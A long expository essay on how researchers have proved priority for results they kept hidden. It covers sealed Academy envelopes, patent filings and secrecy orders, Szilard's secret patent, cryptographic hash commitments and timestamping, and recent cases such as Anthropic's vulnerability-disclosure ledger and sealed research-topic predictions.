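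René Blondlot, a physicist in Nancy, deposited sealed envelopes about N-rays, a kind of radiation that did not exist. He announced the rays in March 1903 and named them after his city. He said that nearly all substances emitted them and that he detected them by a faint brightening of a screen in the dark. Over two years he presented fourteen notes on N-rays to the Academy, and for four of them he had deposited an envelope with a very similar title weeks or months earlier. Other researchers also deposited envelopes on N-rays, and the Academy was still receiving them in early 1905.

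Laboratories in England and Germany could not reproduce the effect, so the journal *Nature* asked the American physicist Robert Wood to investigate. Wood secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed to work, and Blondlot's assistant still saw the rays. When Wood went to put the prism back, the assistant thought Wood was taking it out, and on the next trial swore that he saw nothing. Wood's report of September 1904 ended most of the enthusiasm for N-rays. More than 300 articles on them appeared within three years, many of them before Wood's report.

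Blondlot's four envelopes would have passed the tests of date, authorship, hiding and binding. If a rival had claimed one of those results, Blondlot could have shown that he had written it down first, but the procedure would not have revealed that both men were wrong. Wood could expose the mistake only because Blondlot had also published his claims and let him watch the experiment. Neither Blondlot nor his colleagues ever asked the Academy to open the packets, so the ones on N-rays did them no harm when the rays turned out not to exist.

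An envelope can also contain a good idea that stops short of a discovery. In February 1901 Charles Bertolus, from Saint-Étienne, proposed replacing the carbon filaments in electric lamps with metals that could stand higher temperatures, such as tungsten. When the commission opened his packet in 2010, it found the idea stated concisely, two years before the Hungarian company Tungsram first patented a tungsten lamp. But tungsten is brittle, and Bertolus had not explained how to make a thin filament from it, which was the main difficulty. He had plenty of room to describe a method, unlike Newton in his anagram, but he does not seem to have had one. Mass production had to wait until after 1910, when William Coolidge of General Electric found a way to draw the metal into fine wire.

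### Envelopes at patent offices

Several public offices now run dated deposits on a much larger scale, mostly for inventors and businesses. France's patent office, INPI, offers the Soleau envelope, and the Benelux Office for Intellectual Property has a similar service called the i-DEPOT. INPI's guide for depositors, *Déposer une enveloppe eSoleau* (2025), describes the envelope as a way to establish the date of documents and so support a claim to have been first. Like the Academy's envelope, it creates no property right. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Establish certain proof of the origin and date of the confidential information* recommends it to people about to share confidential information with a business partner, in case the partner later denies that the depositor already had it.

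The Soleau envelope is used far more than the Academy's sealed envelope. INPI received 36,731 Soleau envelopes in 2016, according to its *Chiffres-clés de la propriété industrielle* (2017), about twice as many as the Academy had received between 1735 and 2012. Nearly all were on paper, because the online version opened only that December. The online version replaced the paper envelope in 2023, and INPI's *Rapport annuel 2024* reports 20,488 online deposits in 2024, 44% fewer than the total for 2016.

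INPI keeps a deposit for five years in principle. This is usually long enough for an inventor who is looking for a partner or preparing a patent, but a researcher who fears her result will be dangerous for decades would need a longer term.

In April 2024 INPI added a service that comes closer to what such a researcher needs. It stores confidential documents and releases them to one or more named recipients once conditions set at deposit are met. Johann Bernoulli attached such a condition to his packet in 1701. A researcher could in principle name a safety institute as the recipient and make a rival's publication the condition. But she would have to foresee the right condition, and the service does not check whether the documents are correct.

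The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, tried a service that never held the document. The IPKat (2020), a blog on intellectual property law, reported that the service, WIPO PROOF, launched on 27 May 2020. A customer selected a file, and her browser computed a hash, a short string that acts as the file's fingerprint. Only this string left her computer, according to training slides from WIPO (2020), so WIPO's staff could not read or leak the document. WIPO added the date and time to the string and returned the result as a token.

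The service issued tokens for only twenty months, stopping on 31 January 2022 after member states decided in October 2021 to close it. WIPO said that the market had changed quickly and that it had reconsidered the business case. *WIPO Proof to end in 2022 after poor demand*, in the trade publication Managing IP, cites poor demand in its headline and reports that WIPO's director general, Daren Tang, thought the organisation should not compete with private companies. WIPO promised existing customers five more years of support. *Digital Intellectual Assets*, a page from Singapore's intellectual property office, gives the end date as 31 January 2027.

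According to WIPO, the tokens remain valid indefinitely despite the closure, and anyone who has the original file, its token and WIPO's published certificates can check the token with free software. The software recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the one in the token. An Academy envelope, by contrast, is useful only as long as the Academy keeps it safe.

But WIPO's customers had to keep their own files. The check fails if the customer has changed even a comma. If she loses the file, or dies without telling anyone where it is, the token shows only that she once had some file. If she had left a sealed envelope with the Academy instead, her heirs could still ask for it.

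## Using a patent application to fix a date

A patent application is also a dated deposit, but it can lead to a legal right. The applicant sends a description of the invention to a patent office, which records the date and at first keeps the text confidential. Some inventors have valued the date more than the right. According to *From ciphers to confidentiality*, Huygens obtained Dutch patents for the pendulum clock in 1657 and handed the patent itself to a clockmaker, but he still cited the patents to defend his claim to the invention.

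### How a filing date beats a rival

Before 2013, if two inventors sought the same US patent, it could go to the one who proved they had invented it first, even if the other had filed first. The America Invents Act, which Congress passed in 2011, replaced this rule with one that favours the first inventor to file. Nestor (2026) notes in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the change made filing dates more important.

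Suppose Alice makes a new catalyst in January and files in June, while Bob makes it independently in March and files in May. Alice could have won under the old rule with a dated laboratory notebook, but Bob wins under the new one because he filed first.

A filing date can also take priority over a publication that appeared before anyone outside the patent office had read the application. In April 1938 a US examiner rejected the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard's claims to an apparatus for nuclear transmutation, citing a publication in *Nature*. Szilard had filed in the United States in March 1935, but he had an earlier British application. The US Patent Office told him that a certified copy of it would remove the *Nature* publication as a reference. Under an international treaty, an inventor who files abroad within a year of first filing can keep the original date.

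American law also lets inventors publish first and file up to a year later. If someone else independently discloses the same invention after the inventor publishes, that disclosure does not count against her. Nestor observes that this almost gives inventors an incentive to disclose. A researcher who keeps quiet lacks this protection and must rely on her filing date.

### The provisional application

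The cheapest way to obtain a US filing date is to file a provisional application. *Provisional Application for Patent*, a guide from the United States Patent and Trademark Office, explains that the application needs a written description, any drawings required to understand the invention, a cover sheet naming all the inventors, and a fee. It does not need formal claims, the numbered sentences that define what a patent covers. The office does not examine or publish the application.

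A provisional application lasts twelve months. To benefit from its date, the inventor must file a full application within that time or ask the patent office to convert the provisional into one. If she misses the deadline by up to two months, she can petition to restore the benefit, but she must state that the delay was unintentional, which she cannot honestly do if she delayed on purpose.

Biagioli compares unpublished provisional applications to sealed notes. The patent office supplies the date and will issue certified copies, and the cover sheet names the inventors. The text commits them fairly well to what they filed, because they cannot add to the invention afterward and a later application keeps the early date only for what the provisional supports. They have some freedom in how they later write the claims. A provisional hides the result less well than an anagram does, because the office's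 staff can read the description, although the law requires them to keep it confidential.

A vague provisional application may not support a later, more specific claim. For example, an application that describes only "a metal of the platinum group" may not support a later claim to palladium. The Trade Commissioner Service, a Canadian government body, says that a provisional needs less detail than a conventional application, but the USPTO still requires a description that meets the statutory standard and recommends making it as complete as possible.

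### When the content becomes public

OpenJurist's *35 USC 122* requires the patent office to publish an application promptly once 18 months have passed since the earliest filing date the applicant relies on. Starting with a provisional application therefore does not extend the secrecy.

An applicant can avoid publication at 18 months by requesting nonpublication when she files the full application. She must certify that she has not filed, and will not file, an application for the same invention in another country, or under an international agreement, that requires publication at 18 months. She therefore gives up patent protection in much of the world. According to USPTO's *Rescission of a Nonpublication Request*, she can withdraw the request at any time. The request postpones publication only until the office grants the patent.

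The timeline below is for a hypothetical chemist who files a provisional application on 10 March 2026. In this example, any patent she obtains issues on 12 June 2029. The last column shows what happens if the government imposes a secrecy order, which forbids her to disclose the invention.

| Date | Ordinary full application | Full application with non-publication request | Provisional left to lapse | Full application under a secrecy order |
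|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 March 2026 | Provisional filed; secret | Provisional filed; secret | Provisional filed; secret | Provisional filed; secret |
| 10 March 2027 | Full application filed; secret | Full application filed; secret | Lapses; secret | Full application filed; secret |
| 10 September 2027 | Public soon after this date | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| 12 June 2029 | Patent granted; already public | Public on grant | Secret, with no patent right | No patent; secret until the order ends |

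On the ordinary route, the content becomes public in September 2027 even if the office later refuses the patent. The chemist can prevent this by abandoning the application in time, but she then gives up the patent. PolicyRisk's *Confidential Status of Applications; Publication of Patent Applications* lists applications that are no longer pending among those the office does not publish.

If she lets the provisional lapse, it stays unpublished and she can keep the invention as a trade secret. She could also file the same text again each March, but each new provisional would have only its own filing date. A rival who filed in the summer of 2026 would therefore be ahead of her second application. She could still show a prize committee her certified copy of the first application as evidence that she had written the description by March 2026, but it would not give her a patent.

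### The price of a patent

Brewster, who defended Adams in the Neptune dispute, described a patent as compensation for a secret the community did not already have. In the United States, an applicant must describe the invention in enough detail for a person with ordinary skill in the field to make and use it. Newton's anagram about calculus would have failed this requirement. Such a description removes much of the doubt about what an ordinary inventor had found. But a chemist who wants to withhold a recipe for poison would have to publish the recipe. The patent would let her sue people who used it without permission, but that would give little protection against a poisoner.

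France applied similar reasoning in 1844 to inventors who had left sealed packets with a learned society. Pour la Science quotes the law, under which a packet opened after a patent application does not count as earlier than the application. Suppose Marie deposits a design for a pump in 1850, Jean applies for a patent on the same pump in 1852, and Marie has her packet opened in 1853. She can prove that she had the design two years before he applied, but her packet does not count against his patent. The quoted rule does not cover a packet opened before Jean applied. Using the opening date rather than the deposit date makes sense if a patent is a reward for disclosure, because the public could not use Marie's design while it sat in an archive.

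The law did not stop the Academy of Sciences from giving scientific credit for a sealed packet. In December 1846 it registered one from the American Charles Jackson, which it opened on 18 January 1847. In the packet, Jackson described how inhaling ether made patients insensible during dental operations. The Academy relied on this packet when it awarded a prize each to Jackson and William Morton, another American who claimed the discovery.

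Many scientific results cannot be patented. US courts exclude laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas, and treat mathematical formulas as abstract. The European Patent Convention excludes discoveries, scientific theories and mathematical methods as such. A mathematician therefore cannot patent a theorem, but may be able to patent a machine or an industrial process that uses it.

Many machine-learning findings are also unpatentable because they are facts about how models behave, such as a discovery that models above a certain size learn to deceive their testers. A new training method has a better chance of being patented, particularly if it makes a computer system work better, but the researcher would have to explain the method in the application. Provisional applications are not examined, so she could perhaps file one containing a theorem or an observation about models and obtain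 a certified copy. The copy would give her dated evidence, much like a sealed envelope, but the filing could not lead to a patent.

### Secrecy orders

In the United States, the government can keep an application secret for far longer than 18 months. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office screens applications and sends those that may threaten national security to a government agency for review. If the head of the agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must issue a secrecy order, as USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) explains. The office can still examine the application up to the point of allowing a patent, but it cannot publish it or grant the patent while the order lasts. An order lasts a year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly.

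An inventor who breaks a secrecy order risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. Inventors also find it hard to predict whether they will receive an order, because the list of sensitive technologies is classified. The most recent list the government has released without heavy redaction dates from 1971. Nestor reports that it included inflatable boats and solar photovoltaic generators as well as chemical weapons.

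The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* reproduces the patent office's latest official count, which lists 6,471 secrecy orders in effect at the end of fiscal 2024. That year, agencies obtained 356 new orders, compared with 45 in fiscal 2020, and the office rescinded 40. For fiscal 2025, *National Security and the Suppression of Invention* (2024), a web page evidently updated after its original date, gives a total of 6,543, with 102 new orders and 30 removed. Those numbers are consistent with the official 2024 total but do not come directly from the office.

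Most secrecy orders cover inventions made by the government or its contractors. The official table separately counts orders imposed on private inventors, known as "John Doe" orders. There were 76 in the five years to fiscal 2024, but none in the last of those years.

These inventors keep their filing dates but cannot tell colleagues what they invented. They can petition to have an order lifted, but the USPTO expects only about five such petitions a year. The law also lets them seek compensation. A 1980 congressional report, which Nestor quotes, called that right "more illusory than real".

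Some inventors wait so long for a patent that it is no longer much use. One application for a cipher device, filed in 1936, did not become a patent until 2000, when the technology was long obsolete. The Federation of American Scientists asked the patent office whether anyone had patented the inventions released from secrecy in 2018, and the office said it had no record of any such patents. Some of the inventors may have lost interest, but the secrecy orders had not helped their reputations in the meantime.

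The system is also hardest on inventors who go to the patent office before they publish. In 1979 the director of the National Security Agency said that if an inventor had published in academic journals, there would have been no question of a secrecy order. A researcher who applies for a patent on a dangerous invention before publishing may therefore lose control over whether she can ever discuss it, while a rival who has already published probably faces no order.

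### Szilard's secret patent

Unlike these inventors, who have secrecy imposed on them, Szilard wanted it. In London in 1933, he thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which particles released by one reaction set off the next. He filed a British patent application in June 1934 and completed the specification in April 1935. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, he wanted to prevent harmful uses of the idea, so he offered the patent to the British government free of charge so that secrecy law would cover it. The War Office refused it on 8 October 1935, but the Admiralty accepted it in February 1936. The patent office accepted the specification that March and published it in September 1949.

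Szilard did not know of any element that would sustain the reaction he described in his patent, so the Nuclear Weapon Archive is too generous when it says that the patent made him the legally recognised inventor of the atomic bomb. Scientists did not discover nuclear fission until the end of 1938. In Szilard's main example, carbon and beryllium exchange ordinary neutrons and a heavier kind that nobody had observed. Even if this had worked, each reaction would have set off only one more, whereas a bomb needs the number of reactions to multiply. He also suggested that some elements might release two neutrons after absorbing one, but he could not identify one that would work.

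Leo Szilard's patent application of March 1934 included a claim that named uranium and thorium as examples of elements in which a chain of ordinary neutrons might be possible. He removed that claim from the final specification, so readers of the published patent could not see his best guess, which itself did not include fission.

The patent is good evidence that Szilard was thinking about neutron chain reactions more than four years before the discovery of fission. It could not earn him public credit while it was secret, and by the time it was published the United States had already used two atomic bombs. He gained more from the thinking itself, because it helped him understand the importance of fission as soon as he heard about it.

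Szilard later worked with the Italian physicist Enrico Fermi, and a US patent credits them jointly as inventors of the nuclear reactor. Wellerstein's *Atomic Patents* dates the application to 19 December 1944 and the grant to 17 May 1955. The Atomic Energy Commission (1956) told Szilard in August of that year that the patent office was ready to allow another of his applications, "Chain Reactions", but that it would become a patent only after the government declassified it.

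## Committing to a result with a cryptographic hash

A researcher can seal a document without handing it to an academy or a patent office. Like WIPO PROOF's customers, she keeps the file on her computer and sends out only a hash of it. A full hash commitment also mixes in a random number, so that nobody can test guesses about the contents against the hash.

### What a hash function does

A hash function is a fixed, public procedure that turns a file of any length into a string of a set length, which cryptographers call a hash or digest. The same file always gives the same hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, which people usually write as 64 characters from 0 to 9 and a to f. Krägeloh, Bartholomew and Medvedev (2026), in *Quantum-resistant timestamping for open science*, ran it on a PDF file and got this:

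*28b21e2a4a1176eaae16b8943c235892b13f0ee92f58c1d30a82e2e542ab5da4*

Anyone with the same PDF can compute the same hash, but nobody can reconstruct the PDF from it. Renaming or moving the file doesn't change the hash, but changing a single character inside the file produces a completely different one.

For a commitment to work, the hash function must be one-way, so that someone who has only the hash can do no better than guess inputs and hash each guess. It must also be collision-resistant, which means that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Such pairs exist, because there are more possible files than the 2²⁵⁶ possible SHA-256 hashes. But the best general way to find one is to hash files until any two match, which would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer can make.

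The claimant computes the commitment C from her document m and a long random number r:

C = H(r, m)

H is the hash function. Sendin and Miani (2021), in *Towards Reliable and Transparent Vaccine Phase III Trials with Smart Contracts*, divide the procedure into two phases. In the commit phase, the claimant draws r, then computes and publishes C. In the reveal phase, she reveals r and m, and the checker hashes them again and compares the result with C. Sendin and Miani propose that a vaccine developer commit to the contents of every shot in this way and label it with C. The clinic and the patient could not tell a vaccine from a placebo, and the developer could not relabel the shots after seeing who fell ill.

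The random number and the one-way property keep the document hidden, and collision resistance makes the commitment binding.

In practice, the claimant joins r and m into one file and hashes it. She has to fix the length of r in advance, or she could later move the boundary between the two. If m began "unstable at room temperature", she could treat "un" as the end of r and present the claim as "stable at room temperature".

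### Sealing and opening a document

The chemist who left a vague, unsigned page with a notary could do better with these steps:

1. She writes m. It names palladium, describes the method, includes her data, and carries a title and her name.
2. She draws r, for instance 32 random bytes from her computer's cryptographic random number generator. A birthday or a favourite phrase would be too easy to guess.
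3. She computes C, publishes it and obtains a timestamp for it.
4. She stores r and the exact file m in several places, with a note of which hash function she used and how she joined the two.
5. To open the claim, she releases r and m. Anyone can then recompute C.

*Aca 2.0 Q&A* (Poss, Altmeyer and colleagues, 2014), a proposal for publishing research without publishers, also recommends including the title and the list of authors in the document, so that the hash covers them. This protects the chemist from someone who copies C. Suppose she emails C to a colleague, who posts it under his own name a day before she does. If m didn't include her name, he could wait for her to reveal m and then claim it as his own. Because m does include her name, his earlier posting only helps to prove that she had the result by that date.

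Poss and colleagues suggest using private timestamps to make it safer to share software and data. A researcher would timestamp the hash of her preliminary results, release her tools, and publish her main findings later. If a competitor used the tools and claimed the same results as original, she could produce the dated document.

### How a claimant or a rival can defeat the seal

Without r in the hashed text, anyone can test guesses about a short claim. In Sendin and Miani's vaccine trial, each shot has only two possible contents, so a nurse could hash both words and work out what every label stands for. The chemist would be little better protected if she hashed only the sentence "The catalyst is palladium". A rival could try each of the 118 known elements in 10,000 wordings, for a total of 1.18 million sentences. A computer that tests a million a second would finish in just over a second.

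A 16-byte random number has 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A rival who guessed the exact sentence would still have to find r to confirm it, and at a trillion attempts a second he would need about 10¹⁹ years to try every value. Leibniz could test his guess at Huygens's cipher because the cipher included no random number. The chemist needs a new r for each claim, because opening one claim reveals its r, and a rival could then test guesses at any other short claim that used the same number.

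A chemist who still has m but has lost the random number r would need the same 10¹⁹-year search to open her own commitment.

The chemist can sometimes repair damage to m. Suppose the file is 20,000 bytes long and one byte has changed, but she does not know which. There are 20,000 × 255 = 5.1 million possible corrections, and a computer that tests 10,000 a second would find the original in less than nine minutes. If two bytes have changed, there are about 1.3 × 10¹³ possible corrections, and the same computer would need up to 41 years. Ordinary software can do much worse damage. Krägeloh and colleagues warn that saving a file again can alter its hash even if the user has undone every edit, and that autosave can do this by accident. The chemist should therefore seal a finished file, keep copies that no program will save again, and test one of them against C before she relies on it.

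A claimant can also cheat without breaking the hash function, by sealing many claims and opening only one. Suppose a man wants to appear to have predicted the results of ten experiments, each of which will succeed or fail. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of results. He writes a document for each set, seals each with its own r, and publishes the 1,024 hashes in scattered places. When the last experiment ends, he opens the correct document and doesn't mention the other 1,023.

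Someone who seals all 1,024 possible sets of ten predictions is certain to have a correct one to open. If he sealed only 100 of the sets, his chance would be about 10%. The document he opens matches its hash, and its timestamp predates the experiments. An observer who thinks he sealed only that document will calculate that a guesser had one chance in 1,024 of getting all ten right.

Hashes make this kind of hedging much easier than anagrams or sealed envelopes did, because a computer can produce thousands of hashes in a second and a hash does not show who made it.

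A claimant could commit to many guesses and reveal only the correct ones. The obvious defence is for her to name a numbered public register in advance and enter every commitment there, without deleting any. A judge then counts the commitments she refuses to open and ignores any she made elsewhere. This stops her from producing a lucky guess whose hash she posted somewhere obscure, but she could still start several registers under different names and acknowledge only the most successful.

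*Trust but Verify* (Tsao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to catch omissions when other people have evidence of what is missing. A taxi company commits to its trips with a Merkle tree. It hashes each trip, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash remains. For 1,024 trips this takes ten rounds, and the company can prove that a trip is in the tree by revealing about ten hashes and none of the other trips. It cannot produce such a proof for a trip it left out, and the passenger on that trip can use a signed receipt to report the omission. With a scientist's discarded guesses, nobody else has comparable evidence unless her colleagues or her funder recorded them at the time.

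In 2007 three cryptographers demonstrated a form of hedging that no register could detect. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) announced on 30 November, in *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, that they had correctly predicted the result with a Sony PlayStation 3. They published a hash of the prediction but said they would keep the prediction itself secret so as not to influence voters. According to *PlayStation 3 used to predict next US president* (2007), a notice from Stevens's Amsterdam institute, CWI, the document would stay secret until the day after the election.

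They had computed the hash with MD5, an older function. The blog post *2008 election correctly predicted* (2007) explains that they had made twelve documents with the same MD5 hash, each naming a different person. If one of the twelve won, they could reveal the document naming that person.

In a message to a cryptography mailing list, *PlayStation 3 predicts next US president*, De Weger (2007) described the method as "chosen-prefix collisions combined with multi-collisions". To make a chosen-prefix collision, an attacker chooses two documents and computes data to add to each so that their hashes match. A PDF can hide this data from the reader. MD5 processes a file in order, so once two files have reached the same internal state, adding the same material to both keeps their hashes equal. The attacker can then treat the pair as one document and make it collide with a third, and so on, which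 takes eleven collisions for twelve documents.

MD5 hashes have 128 bits, so a plain search for a collision would take about 2⁶⁴ attempts, or almost 600 years at a billion a second. The three men found one with a games console by exploiting weaknesses in the function.

The attack requires someone to certify a document that the attacker has prepared. William Allen Simpson, objecting to de Weger on the mailing list, called this "a mighty big 'if'". That may be a fair objection for certificates, but a scientist claiming priority always prepares her own document. The random number doesn't prevent the attack either, because she chooses that too. A judge should insist on a function for which nobody has found a collision, such as SHA-256 or the newer SHA-3 family.

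### Getting a date from somebody else

A hash on the claimant's own website has no reliable date, since she controls the site. Krägeloh and colleagues make a similar point about the Open Science Framework, where researchers register study plans in advance. A registration's date depends on the platform's servers, and after a cyberattack or an administrative error nobody outside the platform could verify it.

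One solution is to pay a time-stamping authority, which dates a hash much as WIPO PROOF did. Under RFC 3161, an internet standard for time-stamping, the authority returns the hash with the time and a digital signature. As Poss and colleagues note, users have to trust the authority to use its private signing key properly and keep the key secret. Anyone who stole the key could sign a false date.

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a way to reduce this trust in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). The service links each new hash to everything that came before it. If Cₙ is the nth hash it receives, it computes

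Lₙ = H(Lₙ₋₁, Cₙ)

and at regular intervals it publishes the latest link, for example in a newspaper. Suppose L₅₀₀ appears in a Sunday paper. If the service later wants to slip a backdated claim into position 350, it has to recompute every link from 350 to 500, and the new L₅₀₀ will not match the one in print. To hide the fraud it would have to replace the copies in libraries and attics. Poss and colleagues want universities to maintain and archive chains of this kind for scientific papers.

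A blockchain can replace the newspaper. It is a shared record copied by many independent computers, and each block contains the hash of the previous block. Krägeloh and colleagues describe how a psychologist can hash a file, store the hash in a transaction on the Algorand blockchain for a fraction of a cent, and publish the transaction's number. OpenTimestamps, a free service, timestamps hashes using the Bitcoin blockchain.

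A timestamp can become less secure over time, because cryptographers may find collisions in the hash function or someone may work out the signing key. Krägeloh and colleagues worry that a powerful quantum computer could forge the signatures that most blockchains use, and they chose Algorand because it also offers signatures designed to resist quantum attacks. The danger is greatest where the date depends on a signature alone, as it does with an RFC 3161 token. An attacker who forged a signature still couldn't rewrite an old Bitcoin block without redoing the computing work in all the blocks after it.

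The remedy is to renew the evidence before it fails, and another internet standard, RFC 4998, gives a format for this. Suppose the chemist commits to her recipe in 2026 with SHA-256, and in 2045 cryptographers begin to doubt that function. She hashes r, m and the old timestamp together with a stronger function and has the result timestamped. If somebody learns to forge SHA-256 evidence in 2060, her second timestamp will show that her evidence already existed in 2045. WIPO's assurance that its tokens remain valid indefinitely is therefore too optimistic for a customer who never renews them.

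She can renew the old token without using the document if only the signature is weakening, but she needs m itself if the hash function is weakening. A hazardous finding may have to stay secret for longer than she lives, so somebody else would then need access to the recipe, which would be up to whoever has custody of it.

Missing a renewal does not necessarily invalidate the claim. If an old newspaper or a Bitcoin block shows that C existed in 2026, when nobody could make SHA-256 collisions, the chemist could not have prepared two matching documents then. To cheat later, she would have to find a new document that matches the existing hash, which is much harder than preparing two matching documents together. A judge in 2060 could therefore still accept the document the chemist reveals.

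### Anthropic's ledger of software vulnerabilities

The AI company Anthropic (2026) uses hashes to commit to findings that are temporarily dangerous to disclose. Its Claude models search open-source software for vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit. The company or an outside security firm reports the flaws to the software's maintainers, who get time to fix them before the details become public. Meanwhile, a public ledger lists a hash for each finding that the company has reported or plans to report.

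Coopersmith (2026) told a security mailing list about the site on 23 May 2026, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. At the time, the site showed a total of 1,596 disclosed vulnerabilities. By 2 November the total was 5,087, in 680 projects, and the ledger had 7,349 entries.

Anthropic reveals each ledger entry in stages. Before it notifies the maintainers, it shows only the hash and a commitment date. Once it has sent the report, it adds the status, the date of discovery and severity ratings. When the disclosure window closes, it names the project and the type of flaw. It then normally publishes the sealed document, so anyone can hash it and compare the result with the ledger.

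Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to make this check. The company creates a structured text file that includes a description of the flaw, its location, steps to reproduce it, and a hash of the program that demonstrates it. The fields are in a set order with no spaces between them, so two people who enter the same details will get the same bytes, which avoids most of the trouble with re-saved files. The company then computes the file's 512-bit SHA-3-512 hash.

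The company does not list a random number among the fields. To test a guess about a particular flaw, a rival would have to reproduce the whole description word for word, along with the times and the internal identifier, which looks impractical. But the secrecy depends on how unpredictable those details are, and adding a 16-byte random field would remove the doubt with no drawback.

The ledger handles selective opening quite well. If Anthropic withdraws a finding, its hash and commitment date stay on the list. If the company edits the details, the new version gets a new hash and the old entry stays, marked as withdrawn. Readers can therefore count the withdrawn claims, but they can't see the contents of those withdrawn before being opened. If the company withdraws a finding after publishing it, it may also withhold the report and the sealed document, and then only people who saved a copy can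 check the hash.

The dates are much weaker evidence. In May, Anthropic described the ledger as a way to prove a finding's commitment date without revealing its content. The November description no longer includes that claim. The date comes from Anthropic's own records, and the company warns that it can be earlier than the day the hash was computed or added to the list. Suppose an entry has a commitment date of 1 July but first appeared on 20 July, and an independent researcher reported the same flaw on 10 July. Only someone who already trusted Anthropic's records could take the entry as proof that the company was first.

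Such overlaps do happen. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, found several flaws that the maintainers seemed to have fixed before Anthropic reported them, which may mean that someone else had found them independently. He also mentions a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that another company, AISLE, had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

The company already publishes a hash of the data behind each new version of the dashboard. With little extra work, it could also anchor a hash of the whole ledger in a blockchain every day, which would give each new entry an independent date within about a day of its appearance.

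A claimant also decides when to open her own commitments, and a hash cannot make her open them on time. Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, looked at the ledger almost three weeks after its launch. Anthropic had revealed 27 findings, but another ten had already passed the 90-day limit in its disclosure policy and were still sealed. The policy allows extensions, and he thought its deadlines contradicted one another. He could notice the delay only because the sealed entries were visible in the ledger. By November Anthropic had published many more findings.

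Anthropic relies on outside firms to check that the flaws are real, because the hashes don't show this. By November, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%). Anthropic reported another 3,225 directly to maintainers without this check, and acknowledges that some may be false.

### Sealed bets on research topics

A protocol published in October 2026 has better dates than Anthropic's ledger but lets the public see less. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) describes software that tries to identify biomedical topics before they become popular. Gracia's company, Loxyn, sells the resulting lists and keeps the method secret. He wants recognition for the method without letting others examine it, so he asks readers to judge it by his sealed predictions.

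Each bet is a list of twenty topics. A topic counts as a success, or "champion", if the number of papers on it each year triples within three years and reaches at least 100. It counts as a failure if the number falls by 30% or more. In a test on past years, the software's 120 picks included 85 champions and 3 failures, against 26.7 and 15.1 for random choices from the same candidates. Gracia concedes that this test proves little about the future, because he developed the software already knowing the answers. He has sealed six bets, to be judged in early 2029 and early 2030.

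He hashes each list with SHA-256. For the two most recent bets, he also commits to each position on the list separately, using a different 16-byte random number for each, so he can reveal one topic without exposing the other nineteen to guessing. He records the hashes in a file he calls a manifest and anchors the manifest's hash in the Bitcoin blockchain. The hash of the fifth bet's manifest is anchored in a block dated 7 October 2026, 07:24 UTC.

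| | Anthropic | Gracia |
|---|---|---|
| What is sealed | One software flaw per entry | Lists of twenty research topics |
| Hash function | SHA-3-512 | SHA-256 |
| Random number | None listed | 16 bytes per position in bets 5 and 6 |
| Evidence for the date | The company's own records | Bitcoin blocks |
| Can the public count the sealed claims? | Yes | Not without the private manifests |
| Withdrawn claims | Stay on the public ledger | Declared in the private manifests |
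| Time of opening | When the disclosure window closes | Early 2029 and early 2030 |

The lists have a fixed length, so Gracia can't keep adding topics until one succeeds. He has also written down in advance how he will interpret the results. If the lists do no better than chance, he will publish that his earlier success was an artefact. Five of the six bets cover the same year with different versions of the software, but he has said beforehand that claims about its future performance rest only on the fifth and sixth bets. This stops him from picking whichever version does best and presenting it as the real test.

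But Gracia shows the manifests only under agreement, so the public can confirm that a manifest existed on a certain day but cannot see how many lists it covers. He says that he withdrew some early lists because they contained the same topic twice, and that he declared each withdrawal in a later manifest. That is good practice, but outsiders have to take his word for it. If he published the number of lists in every manifest, with a hash for each list, hedging would be much easier to detect, and he would not have to reveal any topics.

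The bets also show that a precise timestamp proves little if the sealing comes late. Gracia limited the first five to information available by 30 June 2025 but sealed them fourteen to fifteen months later, when the rest of that year's papers had appeared. He says that the software read nothing published after the cut-off, but the Bitcoin record cannot confirm this. He shortened the delay to about three months for the sixth bet. For future bets, he plans to save a dated copy of the data and have a third party run the software or hold the sealed files.

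## Proving that a hidden result is true

Gracia's readers must wait until 2029 to find out whether his hidden method works, because a hash and a Bitcoin block show when he made a prediction, not whether it is right. A claimant who wants to be believed sooner can use her method to solve problems that others set, let a trusted examiner inspect it, or publish a zero-knowledge proof.

### Solving problems while hiding the method

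Challenges work best when the answers are hard to find but easy to check, as the solutions of cubic equations were in the sixteenth century. By the usual account, Antonio Maria Fior challenged Niccolò Tartaglia, a mathematics teacher in Venice, to a contest in 1535, and each man set the other thirty problems. Fior's problems all led to equations of the form x³ + px = q, which his teacher, Scipione del Ferro, had taught him to solve. Tartaglia found his own method just in time, solved all thirty problems and won without revealing the method.

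A judge could check Tartaglia's answers without knowing his method. To confirm that 2 solves x³ + 9x = 26, the judge only had to work out that 8 + 18 = 26. But a contestant could have found that answer by trying small whole numbers, so a careful setter would choose an equation whose solution was harder to guess.

The contest could not show who had discovered the method. If Fior had won, he would have proved that he could solve cubics, but the credit belonged to del Ferro.

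In September 2026 OpenAI said that an unreleased AI model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems in mathematics, but it did not say which ones. Some mathematicians complained that they could not verify claims made without proofs, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. On 6 October OpenAI published the results but did not release the model.

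OpenAI's release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. The company also published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, but not the model's name or the prompts.

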